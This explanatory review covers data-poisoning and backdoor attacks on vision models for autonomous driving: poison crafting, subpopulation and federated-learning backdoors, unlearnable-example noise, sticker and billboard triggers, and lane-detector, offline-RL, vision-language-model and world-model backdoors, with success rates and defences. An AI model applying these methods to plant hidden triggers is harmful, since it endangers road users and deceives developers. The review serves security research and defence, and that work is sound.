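Knowledge of the victim's network made the largest difference for Bullseye Polytope. Knowing the design was of little use without the weights. When Aghakhani and colleagues later tried the same poisons on an extractor with the attacker's design but different weights, the success rate was only 10 per cent. An attacker can partly make up for not knowing the weights by preparing the poisons on several networks. With 250 poisons among 2,500 images, this raised feature collision's success rate on unfamiliar extractors from 17 to 69 per cent.

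The 26 per cent success rate for gradient matching is an average over three network designs. The attack succeeded 45 per cent of the time on ResNet-18, which the attacker had used to make the poisons, but only 8 per cent of the time on VGG11, an older and quite different design. When Geiping and colleagues ran the benchmark with poisons made on all three designs, the average rose to 41 per cent and the rate on VGG11 to 35 per cent.

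Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 44 per cent of trials on TinyImageNet, which is surprising for an attack designed for fine-tuning. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of 500 images each, and the benchmark allowed 250 poisoned images, all from one class. The attacker could therefore alter half of a class, compared with a tenth in CIFAR-10, which may explain much of the result. Bullseye Polytope's lead over gradient matching could be due to chance, since each figure comes from 25 trials and has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

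### Easy and hard targets

An average success rate can also mislead about individual pictures. In a study that first appeared in September 2025 and was revised in September 2026, Xu and colleagues ran gradient matching on 100 plane photographs from the CIFAR-10 test set. They tried all nine wrong labels for each photograph, with a poisoning budget of 1 per cent, and trained eight new networks for each of the 900 combinations.

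The average success rate was 78.94 per cent, but relatively few combinations had rates near it. The attack succeeded every time in 58.67 per cent of combinations and less than 40 per cent of the time in another 17.44 per cent. The average is well above the benchmark's 45 per cent for the same attack and network design. Xu and colleagues trained for 40 passes instead of 200 and attacked only planes, which may account for some of the gap.

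Their ranking of images by how steadily clean networks classify them rests on a measure called ergodic prediction accuracy, or EPA. After every pass through the clean training data, they checked whether each network gave the image its true label:

$$\text{EPA} = \frac{\text{number of correct answers}}{\text{number of networks} \times \text{number of passes}}$$

Xu and colleagues trained 100 networks for 40 passes each, so each image was checked 4,000 times. An image classified correctly in 3,000 of those checks would have an EPA of 0.75.

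They then attacked the 50 steadiest and 50 least steady images in each class. For planes, gradient matching succeeded 93.83 per cent of the time on the least steady images and 47.28 per cent on the steadiest. Bullseye Polytope, used against a frozen extractor, succeeded 95 per cent of the time on the least steady images and 50 per cent on the steadiest, over all classes.

Some of the successful attacks on unsteady images might have succeeded without poison. One car in the study had an EPA of 0.0275, so clean networks almost never recognised it. For a later analysis, Xu and colleagues removed 1,135 of 9,000 pairs of image and wrong label because a clean model already gave the image that label.

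EPA separates the extremes much better than it ranks ordinary images. Among 200 randomly chosen planes, its correlation with gradient matching's success rate was only −0.14. Attacks succeeded 90 per cent of the time on one car with a middling EPA of 0.68, and 22 per cent of the time on another with an EPA of 0.9988. Tests on a different network, VGG-13, also suggest that mainly the steadiest images resist. For one wrong label, the success rate was 9 per cent on those images and 97 per cent on the middle group.

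The pattern did not hold on TinyImageNet. For one wrong label, gradient matching succeeded on 66 per cent of steady images but only 25 per cent of unsteady ones. Xu and colleagues suspect that 500 training images per class are too few for the networks to learn the classes well, and that their predictions during training are therefore too noisy to be informative. This limitation matters for road scenes, which are more varied than the tiny centred objects in CIFAR-10.

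Choosing a good target helped more than poisoning more data. In a test on ten unsteady and ten steady images, poisoning 0.1 per cent of the data succeeded 70 per cent of the time on the unsteady images, while poisoning 5 per cent succeeded only 72.5 per cent of the time on the steady ones.

Success also depended on the target in a small test on a latent diffusion model, a much larger network that generates images. An attack meant to make the model copy a picture's style worked for a detailed scene but failed for one with a simpler layout.

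### Judging attacks and choosing what to protect

Xu and colleagues recommend reporting an attack's success rate on the images whose classifications are most stable, because an average over random targets overstates how well the attack works on difficult ones. They call this a worst-case evaluation, meaning the worst case for the attacker. A defender whose opponent can choose among thousands of images should worry about the easiest target, on which the attacks succeed nearly every time. Reporting success rates for both the hardest and easiest targets would cover both cases.

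They suggest that defenders start with the least steady inputs, for example by having people check them or by comparing several models' answers. The finished model's confidence is no substitute for EPA. In one comparison, the model's average confidence in the correct label was 0.9999 for a group of planes with lower EPA, yet the attack succeeded on them 90.5 per cent of the time. For the group with the highest EPA, the model's confidence was slightly lower, but the attack succeeded 47 per cent of the time.

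EPA requires the true label of each input. A defender who doesn't have it can instead use the share of checks that gave the most common answer. That answer was the true label for 99.55 per cent of the fifth of test images with the steadiest answers, but for only 80 per cent of all test images.

Clean training data is a harder requirement to meet, since a developer who already had enough of it could train on that alone. The method is more useful to someone who has a trusted older dataset and is about to add outside data.

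Another of their measures, which needs only a clean model's weights, is the size of the smallest single training step towards a given wrong label that makes the model output that label. Computing it for all nine wrong labels takes about a second. The step was shorter for the easiest wrong label than for the hardest in eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, all except cats and horses. A carmaker could use this measure to check whether "speed limit" is an unusually easy wrong answer for a particular photograph of a stop sign. But it can't test the frames a car will see in the future, so it would have to test sample photographs and assume that similar views are about as vulnerable.

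## Can poisoning cause errors on a whole class of ordinary images, or on all of them?

An attacker could target a kind of image, such as stop signs covered in snow, rather than a single image, and wait for cars to encounter examples. The attacker can cause these errors by mislabelling training images or by adding faint noise to correctly labelled ones. Adding such noise to the whole training set can ruin the model's accuracy on all images.

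### Wrong labels on one kind of image

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, describe an attack on a subpopulation, a group of similar inputs within the data. The attacker chooses a rule $F$ that gives 1 for images in the group and 0 for all others, then tries to maximise the target damage:

$$\Pr[f_p(x)\neq y \mid F(x)=1]\;-\;\Pr[f(x)\neq y \mid F(x)=1]$$

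Here $f$ is the model trained on clean data, $f_p$ is the poisoned model, and $y$ is the true label. The formula measures how much poisoning raises the error rate within the group. The same increase outside the group is the collateral damage, which the attacker wants to keep small.

Suppose a training set of 100,000 road signs includes 200 snow-covered stop signs. If a network gives the whole group its most common label, an attacker needs to add only 201 snowy stop signs labelled "speed limit", about 0.2 per cent of the data. In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) prove that this attack works almost every time against an idealised model that always treats a group as a unit. Real networks only partly treat groups this way. In 1,626 poisoning experiments on images and text, the researchers found that larger models were markedly more vulnerable, which they attribute to larger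 models being better able to memorise small groups.

In their main image experiment, Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and the victim a different 25,000. The attacker trained a network, used its features to sort the images into 100 clusters, and added copies of one cluster's images, all with the same wrong label, to the victim's training set. The victim fine-tuned every layer of VGG-16, a large network already trained on ImageNet.

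Adding 126 mislabelled images, about 0.5 per cent of the training set, raised the error rate on new, unaltered test images from the worst-hit cluster by 74 percentage points. When the attacker added about as many mislabelled images as the cluster had correctly labelled ones, the error rate rose by an average of 61.6 points across the five worst-hit clusters. The error rate on images outside the targeted cluster rose by an average of 1.3 points.

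Those five clusters were the worst hit of 100, so a typical cluster suffers less. The attack also depended heavily on finding groups of images that the victim's network represents similarly. When the attacker formed the clusters with a different network, the damage to the worst-hit ones fell to about 16 points. Groups defined by human descriptions were also harder to attack. In a test on face photographs, the five worst-hit groups defined by age and race suffered 19.2 points of damage on average, against 33.5 for the five worst-hit clusters. "Stop signs in snow" is a human description too, and a network may not represent such signs similarly.

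Choosing targets from one cluster also helps when the attacker can't change labels. Jagielski and colleagues ran gradient matching, the attack that steers training with small pixel changes, against 30 targets at once. It succeeded on 13.4 per cent of targets when they came from a single cluster and 7.2 per cent when they were chosen at random from a single class. Both rates are far below those for single targets, so controlling the labels seems to matter much more for attacks on groups.

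### Triggers that some photographs already contain

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, made a network classify certain cars as birds. They used the term "semantic backdoor" for a backdoor that responds to something in the scene. They tried three triggers that already appeared in CIFAR-10: green paint (30 images), racing stripes (21) and a wall with vertical stripes behind the car (12). The attacker therefore did not have to add anything to a picture, in training or afterwards.

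The attack took place in federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a shared model on their own data and a server combines the results. Each round, the server picked 10 of 100 participants and updated the shared model $G$:

$$G_{\text{new}} = G + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{10}(L_i - G)$$

Here $L_i$ is the model that participant $i$ sends back, and $\eta$ sets the size of the update. With $n = 100$ and $\eta = 1$, each participant's change is divided by 100. The attacker trained a model $X$ on ordinary images mixed with green cars labelled "bird", then multiplied its difference from $G$ by 100 before sending it. The multiplication undoes the division, and late in training the honest participants' changes are small and mostly cancel each other out, so the shared model becomes almost exactly $X$.

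After a single submission, the shared model classified nearly 100 per cent of the test images with the trigger as birds. That rate declined gradually as honest participants kept training in later rounds, and accuracy on the main task was unaffected. The backdoor triggered by a striped wall lasted longer than the one triggered by green paint, perhaps because green cars look more like the other participants' pictures.

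Strictly speaking, this is model poisoning, because the attacker alters the network's parameters as well as the data. An attacker using only wrong labels failed to plant the backdoor in a single round. Over repeated rounds, such an attacker had to control 20 per cent of the participants to match the full attack's results with 1 per cent.

The success rate was also measured on very few photographs. For each trigger, Bagdasaryan and colleagues kept three images out of the attacker's training data and tested on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of them. Jagielski and colleagues object that the experiment targeted specific images and did not check whether the attack generalised to other green cars. Testing on held-out images did check this to some extent, but three photographs are weak evidence about green cars in general.

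An ordinary test set would probably not reveal such a backdoor, because the trigger is too rare for the errors to lower overall accuracy much. Breaking the results down by class would not help much either, because the few green cars would be averaged with a thousand other cars. A tester would have to think to sort the cars by colour. Even that would fail if the attacker also labelled the test set, because "bird" would count as the right answer.

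Bagdasaryan and colleagues also consider triggers that never appear in ordinary scenes, such as a special hat that only the attacker owns. They imagine a backdoor that makes self-driving cars read a certain advertisement as a stop sign, wherever the advertiser puts it up.

#### How clean-image backdoors differ

In the similar term "clean-image backdoor", "clean" refers to the training images, which the attacker leaves unaltered while changing some of their labels. The image that later fools the model has usually been altered. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) gives each training image a simple score based on the pixels in its bottom-right corner and relabels the highest-scoring ones. The attacker can then raise any new image's score by slightly changing that corner. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues,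 2025) uses an image-generating network to alter the test image. Its attack succeeded 97.9 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 with 0.5 per cent of the images outside the target class mislabelled.

The two categories overlap. Since the trigger has to exist in untouched training pictures, some untouched test pictures will have it too, and *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* counts these as a second way to activate the backdoor. If 5 per cent of images contain the trigger and the model learns the rule perfectly, it will misread roughly 5 per cent of ordinary images. These errors can expose an attacker who wants to stay hidden. Earlier methods often reduced clean accuracy by more than 8 percentage points to achieve an attack success rate above 50 per cent, while Xu, Yang and colleagues kept the loss below 1 point.

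An attack published in 2022 by Chen and colleagues fits both descriptions. It works on models that list everything in a picture, and its trigger is a combination of objects, such as a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light. The attacker changes only the labels, then waits for photographs that contain all three. When Xu, Yang and colleagues retested the attack on two photo collections, it succeeded 87.5 per cent of the time on one and 85.2 per cent on the other. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* argues that the attack is not a traditional backdoor, because the attacker can't activate it at will. But it is a better example than the green cars of data poisoning that causes errors on ordinary scenes, because it needs no access to the model's parameters.

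### Noise that makes training too easy

An attacker can also cause widespread errors without changing any labels. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) developed one such method, error-minimising noise, in *Unlearnable Examples* to protect privacy. People would add faint noise to their photographs before posting them, so that a company that collected the pictures without permission could not train a useful model on them. The same noise works as a poison if someone slips it into a developer's training data.

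The higher the probability $p$ that a network already gives an image's correct label, the less training on that image changes the network. With the usual loss, $-\ln p$, the gradient with respect to the correct label's score has size $1-p$, which is 0.5 when $p = 0.5$ but only 0.01 when $p = 0.99$. If noise added to a picture of a bird raises $p$ to 0.99 before the network has learned what a bird looks like, the network learns almost nothing more from that picture.

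To find such noise, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ is the network's parameters, $\delta$ is the noise and $\epsilon$ limits how far any pixel may change. Both the network and the noise lower the same loss. The attacker trains a network for a few steps on the noisy images, adjusts the noise to make those images easier still, and repeats until the network makes almost no errors on them. The attacker then publishes the noisy images with their correct labels.

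The noise can be different for each image or the same for every image in a class. With one pattern per class, the victim's network can get every training label right by recognising the patterns, without learning what wings or wheels look like. A new photograph has no pattern, and the network has learned little else that it can use to classify it. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, using one pattern per class lowered the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 94.95 to 16.42 per cent, where random guessing would give 10. Separate noise for each image lowered it to 19.93 per cent.

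*Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) offers a simpler explanation for both versions. A linear model trained on only the noise from each image and the image's label fitted 100 per cent of the labels, while the same kind of model trained on the clean images fitted only 49.9 per cent. The noise is therefore a shortcut, like the grass that networks sometimes use to recognise cows. Yu and colleagues also generated simple patterns in seconds, without minimising any network's error, and these did as much damage as the optimised noise. This suggests that the network learns something from the poisoned images that is useless on clean ones.

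### The traffic-sign experiment

Hapuarachchi, Dang and Xiong (2025), in *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles*, tried error-minimising noise on two sets of road-sign photographs, a German set with 31,367 training images in 43 classes and a Chinese set with 3,336 in 58. They added one noise pattern per class to every training image, trained a ResNet-18, and tested it on clean photographs.

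| Largest pixel change (out of 255) | German signs | Chinese signs |
|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 99.90% | 98.56% |
| 4 levels | 52.10% | 70.26% |
| 8 levels | 22.38% | 45.44% |
| 16 levels | 10.6% | 25.18% |

The noise is barely visible at 4 levels and slightly visible at 16. The attacker used the same network design as the victim, which probably helped the attack.

Hapuarachchi and colleagues transformed the training images to disrupt the noise while keeping the signs recognisable. Their program applies a randomly chosen transformation to the whole training set, trains a network and tests it on clean photographs. If the accuracy is too low, it adds another transformed copy of the training set and trains again. Converting the images to greyscale was alone enough to bring accuracy back above 99 per cent for the weaker noise on the German signs. Greyscale gives a pixel's three colour channels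 a single value, which removes noise that differs between them. Against the 16-level noise, they also needed random changes to brightness and hue, and inverted colours. Accuracy then recovered to 96.05 per cent on the German signs and 98.08 per cent on the Chinese ones, compared with 91.52 and 96.04 per cent for adversarial training.

The recovery may not carry over to more varied pictures. *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (Dang, Sura and Xiong, 2026) describes a method that searches a larger set of transformations for those that most disrupt the shortcut. It raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to only 80.0 per cent, about 15 points below that of a network trained on clean data. Road signs are probably easier to learn from distorted images because they have standard designs with a few bold shapes.

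Hapuarachchi and colleagues also trained a small network to distinguish poisoned images from clean ones, and it was right between 99.11 and 99.97 per cent of the time. But half of its training images were poisoned with the same attack, and a developer who has never seen the attacker's noise would not have those examples.

A more basic weakness is that the attack must poison nearly all the training data to work. When Hapuarachchi and colleagues poisoned 95 per cent of the training images, accuracy stayed above 90 per cent. The remaining 5 per cent of the German set, about 1,570 images or 36 per class on average, was evidently enough to learn the signs. Similarly, when Huang, Ma and colleagues poisoned 80 per cent of CIFAR-10, accuracy was about 87 per cent, slightly higher than the 84.3 per cent they got by training on the clean fifth alone. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) describes a newer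 method that lowered accuracy slightly when it poisoned 10 to 30 per cent of the images, but at higher shares the model was again slightly more accurate than one trained on the clean images alone.

### Would anyone deploy such a model?

A sign reader that is right 10.6 per cent of the time would fail any reasonable test. Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* about poisoning that lowers a model's performance, and think such a model is unlikely to reach production. They are more worried about backdoors, though they knew of no poisoning incidents of any kind involving autonomous vehicles.

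This is a good objection to the traffic-sign attack as Hapuarachchi and colleagues ran it, but it holds only if the developer has clean test images. Developers often collect one large dataset and set part of it aside for testing. If an attacker has added the noise to the whole dataset, the test images contain the same shortcut as the training images, and the model should score very well in testing but do badly on real roads. Testing the model on a few hundred photographs from the developer's own cars would reveal the problem.

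The objection is much weaker when the attacker poisons only one class. Huang, Ma and colleagues added noise only to CIFAR-10's bird pictures, using one pattern for the whole class. The network misread almost all clean test birds but still recognised the other nine classes. In a face-recognition test, they added noise to the training photographs of 50 people out of 10,575. The model recognised those 50 in 16 per cent of clean photographs, compared with 86 per cent for everyone else. If every person appears equally often in the test set, this lowers overall accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points. The attacker still has to poison nearly every picture of the chosen class, but for a rare road sign that could be few images.

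Checking accuracy class by class would reveal the failure on birds, but could easily miss a subpopulation attack that makes the model misread only snowy stop signs while it still reads most stop signs correctly. The attack on CIFAR-10 was detectable in principle because it also lowered accuracy on images outside the targeted cluster by 1.3 points, which reduced overall accuracy more than the errors on the cluster itself did. But a developer who had never trained a clean version of the model for comparison would probably see an accuracy of 84 or 85 per cent as normal for that network.

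Fernández Llorca and colleagues suggest that auditing a model's accuracy on ordinary data also tests indirectly for poisoning. Whether an audit detects an attack on a small group depends on which data the auditor collects. Jagielski and colleagues think a varied, carefully labelled test set might reveal their attack, but its builder would have to know which groups an attacker might choose.

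## What has been demonstrated against self-driving systems?

Most published poisoning attacks on driving systems are backdoors. Some are triggered by a sticker that an attacker has to put up, while others are triggered by things a car could meet in ordinary traffic, such as a delivery rider or two cars overtaking at once. Most of the experiments ended once the poisoned model gave a wrong output, without letting it steer a real or simulated vehicle.

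### Signs and traffic lights

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) carried out the yellow-sticker attack on stop signs. Their attacker is an outside firm that trains a sign-reading network for a customer and can change both the training program and the data. The customer accepts the network only if it reaches an agreed accuracy on photographs the firm has never seen.

In their main test, Gu and colleagues used 8,612 images of American road signs and Faster R-CNN, a network that finds objects in a picture and then classifies them, in this case as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. They digitally added a yellow square or a picture of a bomb or flower, about the size of a Post-it note, to some of the training signs and labelled the marked stop signs as speed limits. The poisoned networks classified between 90.3 and 94.2 per cent of marked stop signs as speed limits. In a similar test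 on handwritten digits, the attack worked when marked images made up 10 per cent of the training set.

Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the photographed sign as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence, but the test did not involve a vehicle.

Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0 per cent before poisoning and between 87.1 and 90.2 per cent afterwards, depending on the trigger. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell further, from 88.3 per cent to 82.9 per cent with the yellow square and 76.3 per cent with the bomb, although Gu and colleagues weren't trying to cause this drop. A customer who checked only the average would have seen a drop of 2.9 points for the bomb and missed the 12-point drop on speed-limit signs.

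The backdoor also partly survived retraining. Gu and colleagues imagined a second customer who downloads the American network and retrains its last layers on clean photographs of Swedish signs. The new network performed about 25 per cent worse on average when the trigger was present. The likely reason is that the feature extractor, which the customer does not retrain, contained some neurons that responded only to the trigger.

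#### Billboards that predict the lights

Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Bait and Switch*, poisoned a traffic-light classifier without touching its data files or labels. Their attacker rents electronic billboards at junctions where a carmaker is collecting training images. During collection, each billboard shows a dog when the light is green, a cat when it is red and a fish when it is yellow. A human labeller correctly records the colour of the light. But the animal indicates the colour as reliably as the light does, so the network may learn to use the animals. Once the cars are in service, the attacker changes which animal appears with which colour.

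Patel and colleagues tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator. They trained a ResNet-18 on the traffic lights of one simulated town, where it reached 99.57 per cent accuracy. In another town, with 37 lights, its accuracy fell to 65.51 per cent, which gave the developer a reason to retrain it there. Retraining on clean data raised accuracy to 98.25 per cent, even with billboards in the test scenes, so the billboards alone cause few errors in a network trained on clean data.

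When 3 of the 37 lights had the attacker's billboards during retraining, accuracy at those lights fell to 77 per cent after the swap. It fell to 62 per cent with 18 billboards and 34 per cent with all 37. The swap paired every colour with the wrong animal, so a network that used only the billboards would have scored zero. Even the most heavily poisoned network apparently still used some information from the lights.

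The errors also spread to junctions that had no billboards during retraining. With 3 poisoned lights, accuracy was 85 per cent when the attacker put billboards in new places. Moving the billboards a few metres made little difference.

In this attack, the traffic lights are ordinary, but the attacker alters the scene around them. Patel and colleagues report no test in which the billboards were missing or showed normal advertisements, so it is unclear whether the poisoned network would fail in an unaltered scene. If it has learned to associate dogs with green lights, a dog food advertisement beside a red light might make it misread the light.

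### Lanes

A lane detector outputs points along the lane boundaries, and the driving software uses them to decide where to steer. An attacker can therefore affect steering by moving the points, without making the network mistake one object for another.

Han and colleagues used a pair of traffic cones as their trigger. They poisoned between 20 and 100 of the 3,626 training pictures in TuSimple, a public set of motorway images, or 0.6 to 2.8 per cent. In each poisoned picture, they added the cones and labelled a lane boundary as running in the wrong direction. They then trained four lane detectors of different designs on the poisoned set.

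An attack success rate is awkward when the answer is a line, because two attacks with the same rate can push a car off course by very different amounts. Han and colleagues therefore measured the angle between the direction the car should take and the direction the detector gives it:

$$\alpha = \arccos\frac{\overrightarrow{P_sP_g}\cdot\overrightarrow{P_sP_t}}{\lVert\overrightarrow{P_sP_g}\rVert\,\lVert\overrightarrow{P_sP_t}\rVert}$$

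Here $P_s$ is the car's position, $P_g$ is the point it should head for, and $P_t$ is the point that the detector's output would send it to. If the right point is 10 units straight ahead and the detector's is 4 units to the left of that, the angle is about 22 degrees. The poisoned detectors erred by about this much when the cones were in view:

| Lane detector | Average error on clean images | Average error with the cones |
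|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 0.8° | 23.1° |
| LaneATT | 0.6° | 25.7° |
| UltraFast | 0.5° | 18.5° |
| PolyLaneNet | 2.7° | 24.0° |

Unpoisoned detectors were off by only 0.8 to 3.1 degrees on the images with cones, so the cones did little harm without the backdoor. With 20 poisoned images, the average error was already between 15.8 and 24.6 degrees, and poisoning more images added little. Each average comes from 50 test images.

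Han and colleagues also ran the poisoned detectors on two real vehicles, a Baidu Apollo development car and a small unmanned ground vehicle, in a car park and on a road. In one test, the small vehicle's detector misread a right-hand bend as a left-hand one, and the vehicle turned left and hit the trees at the roadside. Han and colleagues had trained that detector on poisoned images with correct-looking labels, using an image-scaling attack to hide the poisoning. They document the road tests with pictures and videos but do not count successes and failures, so the tests show that the attack can work on a vehicle, not how often it does.

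#### Mud and cones that blend in

Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, made the triggers look more natural by using an image generator to paint a patch of mud or a traffic cone into road images so that it matched its surroundings. Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model asked to look for anomalies, flagged only 6 of 100 poisoned images with cones and 3 of 100 with mud.

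Unlike Han and colleagues' attacker, this attacker needs to know which lane detector the victim will use, and poisons a larger share of the training images, 10 per cent. Depending on the attacker's choice, the poisoned detectors missed the lanes entirely, shifted them sideways by 60 pixels or rotated them by 9 degrees.

Liao and colleagues attacked four lane detectors using mud as the trigger. Average success rates were between 81 and 95 per cent on the TuSimple dataset and between 67 and 76 per cent on CULane, a larger dataset that includes busy city streets. Poisoning lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 3.1 percentage points.

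For shifted and rotated lanes, these success rates are percentages of points along the lane, not of whole images. A point counts as a success if it lies within 20 pixels of the attacker's chosen position. A 9-degree rotation moves roughly the first 125 pixels of a lane by less than that, so a detector that ignored the trigger would probably still score some successes. The 60-pixel shift is a better test because it moves every point by more than 20 pixels.

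Liao and colleagues then took 100 photographs of real cones on four closed roads, by day and by night. A poisoned LaneATT detector shifted the lanes as intended with a success rate of 57 per cent. Adding artificial rain, blur or obstructions to the photographs lowered the rate to between 45 and 49 per cent. They attribute the lower success rate to not having retrained the detector on images from these roads. The detector did not drive a car in this test.

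Real mud might set off the backdoor by accident. Liao and colleagues made this less likely by choosing triggers that look unlike anything common in the datasets, partly to protect clean accuracy. But the mud doesn't seem to need an exact position. On CULane, LaneATT lost 81.65 per cent of lanes when the attacker had placed the mud in the most sensitive part of each training image, and 80.97 per cent when the placement was random.

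### Models that choose the car's actions

Some driving systems use a single network that turns sensor data into steering and throttle commands. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, attacked networks of this kind that learn by offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed collection of recorded drives, each with scores for progress and reaching the destination. The attacker, who might work for an annotation firm, adds drives in which the car does something dangerous and receives a good score.

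The trigger is a pattern of movement by other cars. In the simplest version, two cars pass the victim at the same time, one on each side, which makes the victim suddenly turn left. A formal rule specifies which areas of road the attacker's cars must enter and when, so a computer can check whether a set of movements counts as the trigger.

Chen and colleagues ran the attack in MetaDrive, another driving simulator, with 10 per cent of the data poisoned. On the easiest maps, both the clean and the poisoned agents completed all 100 test drives without the trigger. When the trigger appeared, the poisoned agents failed on 90 to 100 per cent of drives, depending on the manoeuvre. On the hardest maps, the clean agent failed on 18 per cent of drives, while the poisoned agents failed on 21 to 33 per cent without the trigger and 56 to 100 per cent with it.

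The attack's effect also depended on the learning method. An agent that simply copied the recorded actions failed on 35 per cent of the hardest drives without the trigger and 31 per cent with it, so the attack had no visible effect on its ability to finish them.

In these tests, MetaDrive gave the network the car's speed and heading and lidar-based measurements of its surroundings, but no camera images. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about image recognition, but it is one of the few in which a poisoned model controlled a vehicle, though only in simulation.

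#### When ordinary overtaking sets off the backdoor

Chen and colleagues treated the most relevant result for ordinary inputs as a defect. Their early agents also turned left when only one car overtook, an error any driver could have caused, because the network barely distinguished one passing car from two. In scenes with movements similar but not identical to the trigger, these agents failed on 78 to 100 per cent of drives.

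To correct this, Chen and colleagues added drives that showed similar movements followed by the right response. Failures in those scenes then fell to 13 per cent or less. They added as many of these drives as poisoned ones, so the attacker actually supplied considerably more of the data than the stated 10 per cent.

Normal testing might not have exposed the uncorrected agents. On the easiest maps, they averaged a score of 373 in drives without a trigger, compared with 377 for the corrected version. The test drives evidently contained little traffic that resembled the trigger. A carmaker that tested on quiet roads could miss such a fault, even though overtaking is one of the most common events on a motorway.

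The exact trigger can also occur by chance. Two cars may well pass a slower one on both sides of a three-lane road, though not necessarily with the timing the backdoor requires.

#### Graffiti and translated questions

*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a vision-language model that answers written questions about the view from a car's six cameras. The trigger is graffiti on a wall in view, combined with a question in a different language from the one used in training, such as Chinese instead of English. When both are present, the model gives an answer that the attacker has chosen.

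The tests covered two versions of the model, with 235 million and 769 million parameters, and used a public set of questions and answers about driving scenes. With 2.5 per cent of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded 75 per cent of the time on both versions. With 10 per cent poisoned, it always succeeded. False alarms occurred on at most 0.56 per cent of clean examples. Every success rate is a multiple of 5 per cent, which suggests each comes from about 20 examples, so small differences between them mean little.

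The translation accounts for most of the attack's success. When Wang and colleagues trained models to respond to graffiti alone, average success was 30 per cent on the smaller model and 12 per cent on the larger. With translation alone, it was 85 and 95 per cent. The full trigger averaged 90 per cent on the larger model, slightly less than translation alone.

The graffiti varies in style and position, so real graffiti might serve as the visual half of the trigger. If so, a passenger who asks in Chinese about a street with graffiti could activate the backdoor by accident. The false-alarm figures cover only clean examples, so it is unclear how the model backdoored with the full trigger would respond to a Chinese question about a bare wall.

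Poisoning had mixed effects on the quality of the model's normal answers, though Wang and colleagues emphasise the improvement. On the smaller model, BLEU-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, rose from 62.0 to an average of 64.4. Two other measures of answer quality, ROUGE-L and CIDEr, fell slightly. These scores would give a developer little reason to suspect an attack. The experiment involved no driving, and a false answer would affect a car's movement only if the car acted on it.

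#### A rider who disappears

A video world model predicts the next few frames of a video. Some experimental driving systems use these predictions to plan, since a car's path must account for where a cyclist will be as well as where the cyclist is now. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) trained such a model to predict that a certain kind of road user is about to vanish.

The trigger is an oncoming delivery rider in yellow. In each poisoned clip, the rider appears in the first four frames but not in the next four, which are the original footage of a clear road. The attacker poisons only the world model. A separate network, which turns the world model's predictions into a path for the car, learns from clean data.

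Shuai and colleagues tested the attack on VaViM, an open-source world model, using front-camera clips from nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset. They had 28,130 training clips and poisoned 2.5 or 5 per cent of those used for fine-tuning. They measured how often the rider vanished from the predicted video and how often the path continued forward when the car should have slowed or stopped.

| Model and road user | Rider or bicycle vanishes | Unsafe path | Both |
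|---|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned, yellow rider | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% poisoned, yellow rider | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% poisoned, yellow rider | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |
| 5% poisoned, blue rider | 34.2% | 29.7% | 24.6% |
| 5% poisoned, yellow bicycle | 39.9% | 36.8% | 31.4% |

The figures for the unpoisoned model support the idea that a rider vanishing from the prediction leads to an unsafe path. The path was unsafe about two-thirds of the time when the rider vanished, compared with about 6 per cent of the time when the rider stayed.

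The poisoned models predicted video and paths slightly better than the unpoisoned model on clean clips, so standard tests would not have revealed the attack.

This backdoor comes closest to causing errors on ordinary inputs. Delivery riders in yellow are a normal sight in many cities, so an attacker who had poisoned the model would only have to wait for one to come along, and that rider would be the victim. However, Shuai and colleagues inserted the riders into existing footage and did not test the model on real riders.

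The poison may also have made the model worse at handling riders who did not match the trigger and whom the attacker did not target. With a rider in blue, the poisoned model made the full chain of errors 24.6 per cent of the time, about twice the rate for the unpoisoned model with a rider in yellow. The comparison is rough because the table has no unpoisoned result for blue riders.

### From a wrong output to a crash

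A wrong model output may not cause a crash, because it passes through other layers of software before the car acts on it. Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe a planning layer, which combines the car's position, traffic rules, signal states and the predicted movements of other road users, and a control layer, which steers and brakes. Another layer manages faults. Some cars also carry a detailed digital map that includes signs and traffic lights. If a poisoned network misclassifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the planner may still get the correct sign from the map.

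Sensors other than cameras can catch some errors more easily than others. Lidar, which measures distances with laser light, might detect a rider whom the world model has erased, but it is much less useful for reading the number on a sign. Shuai and colleagues used only the front camera and did not simulate the car's movement after the wrong prediction, so their 86.2 per cent is a rate of unsafe plans, not collisions. Han and colleagues mention only a camera on each of their vehicles, which may help explain why nothing stopped the smaller one from hitting the trees.

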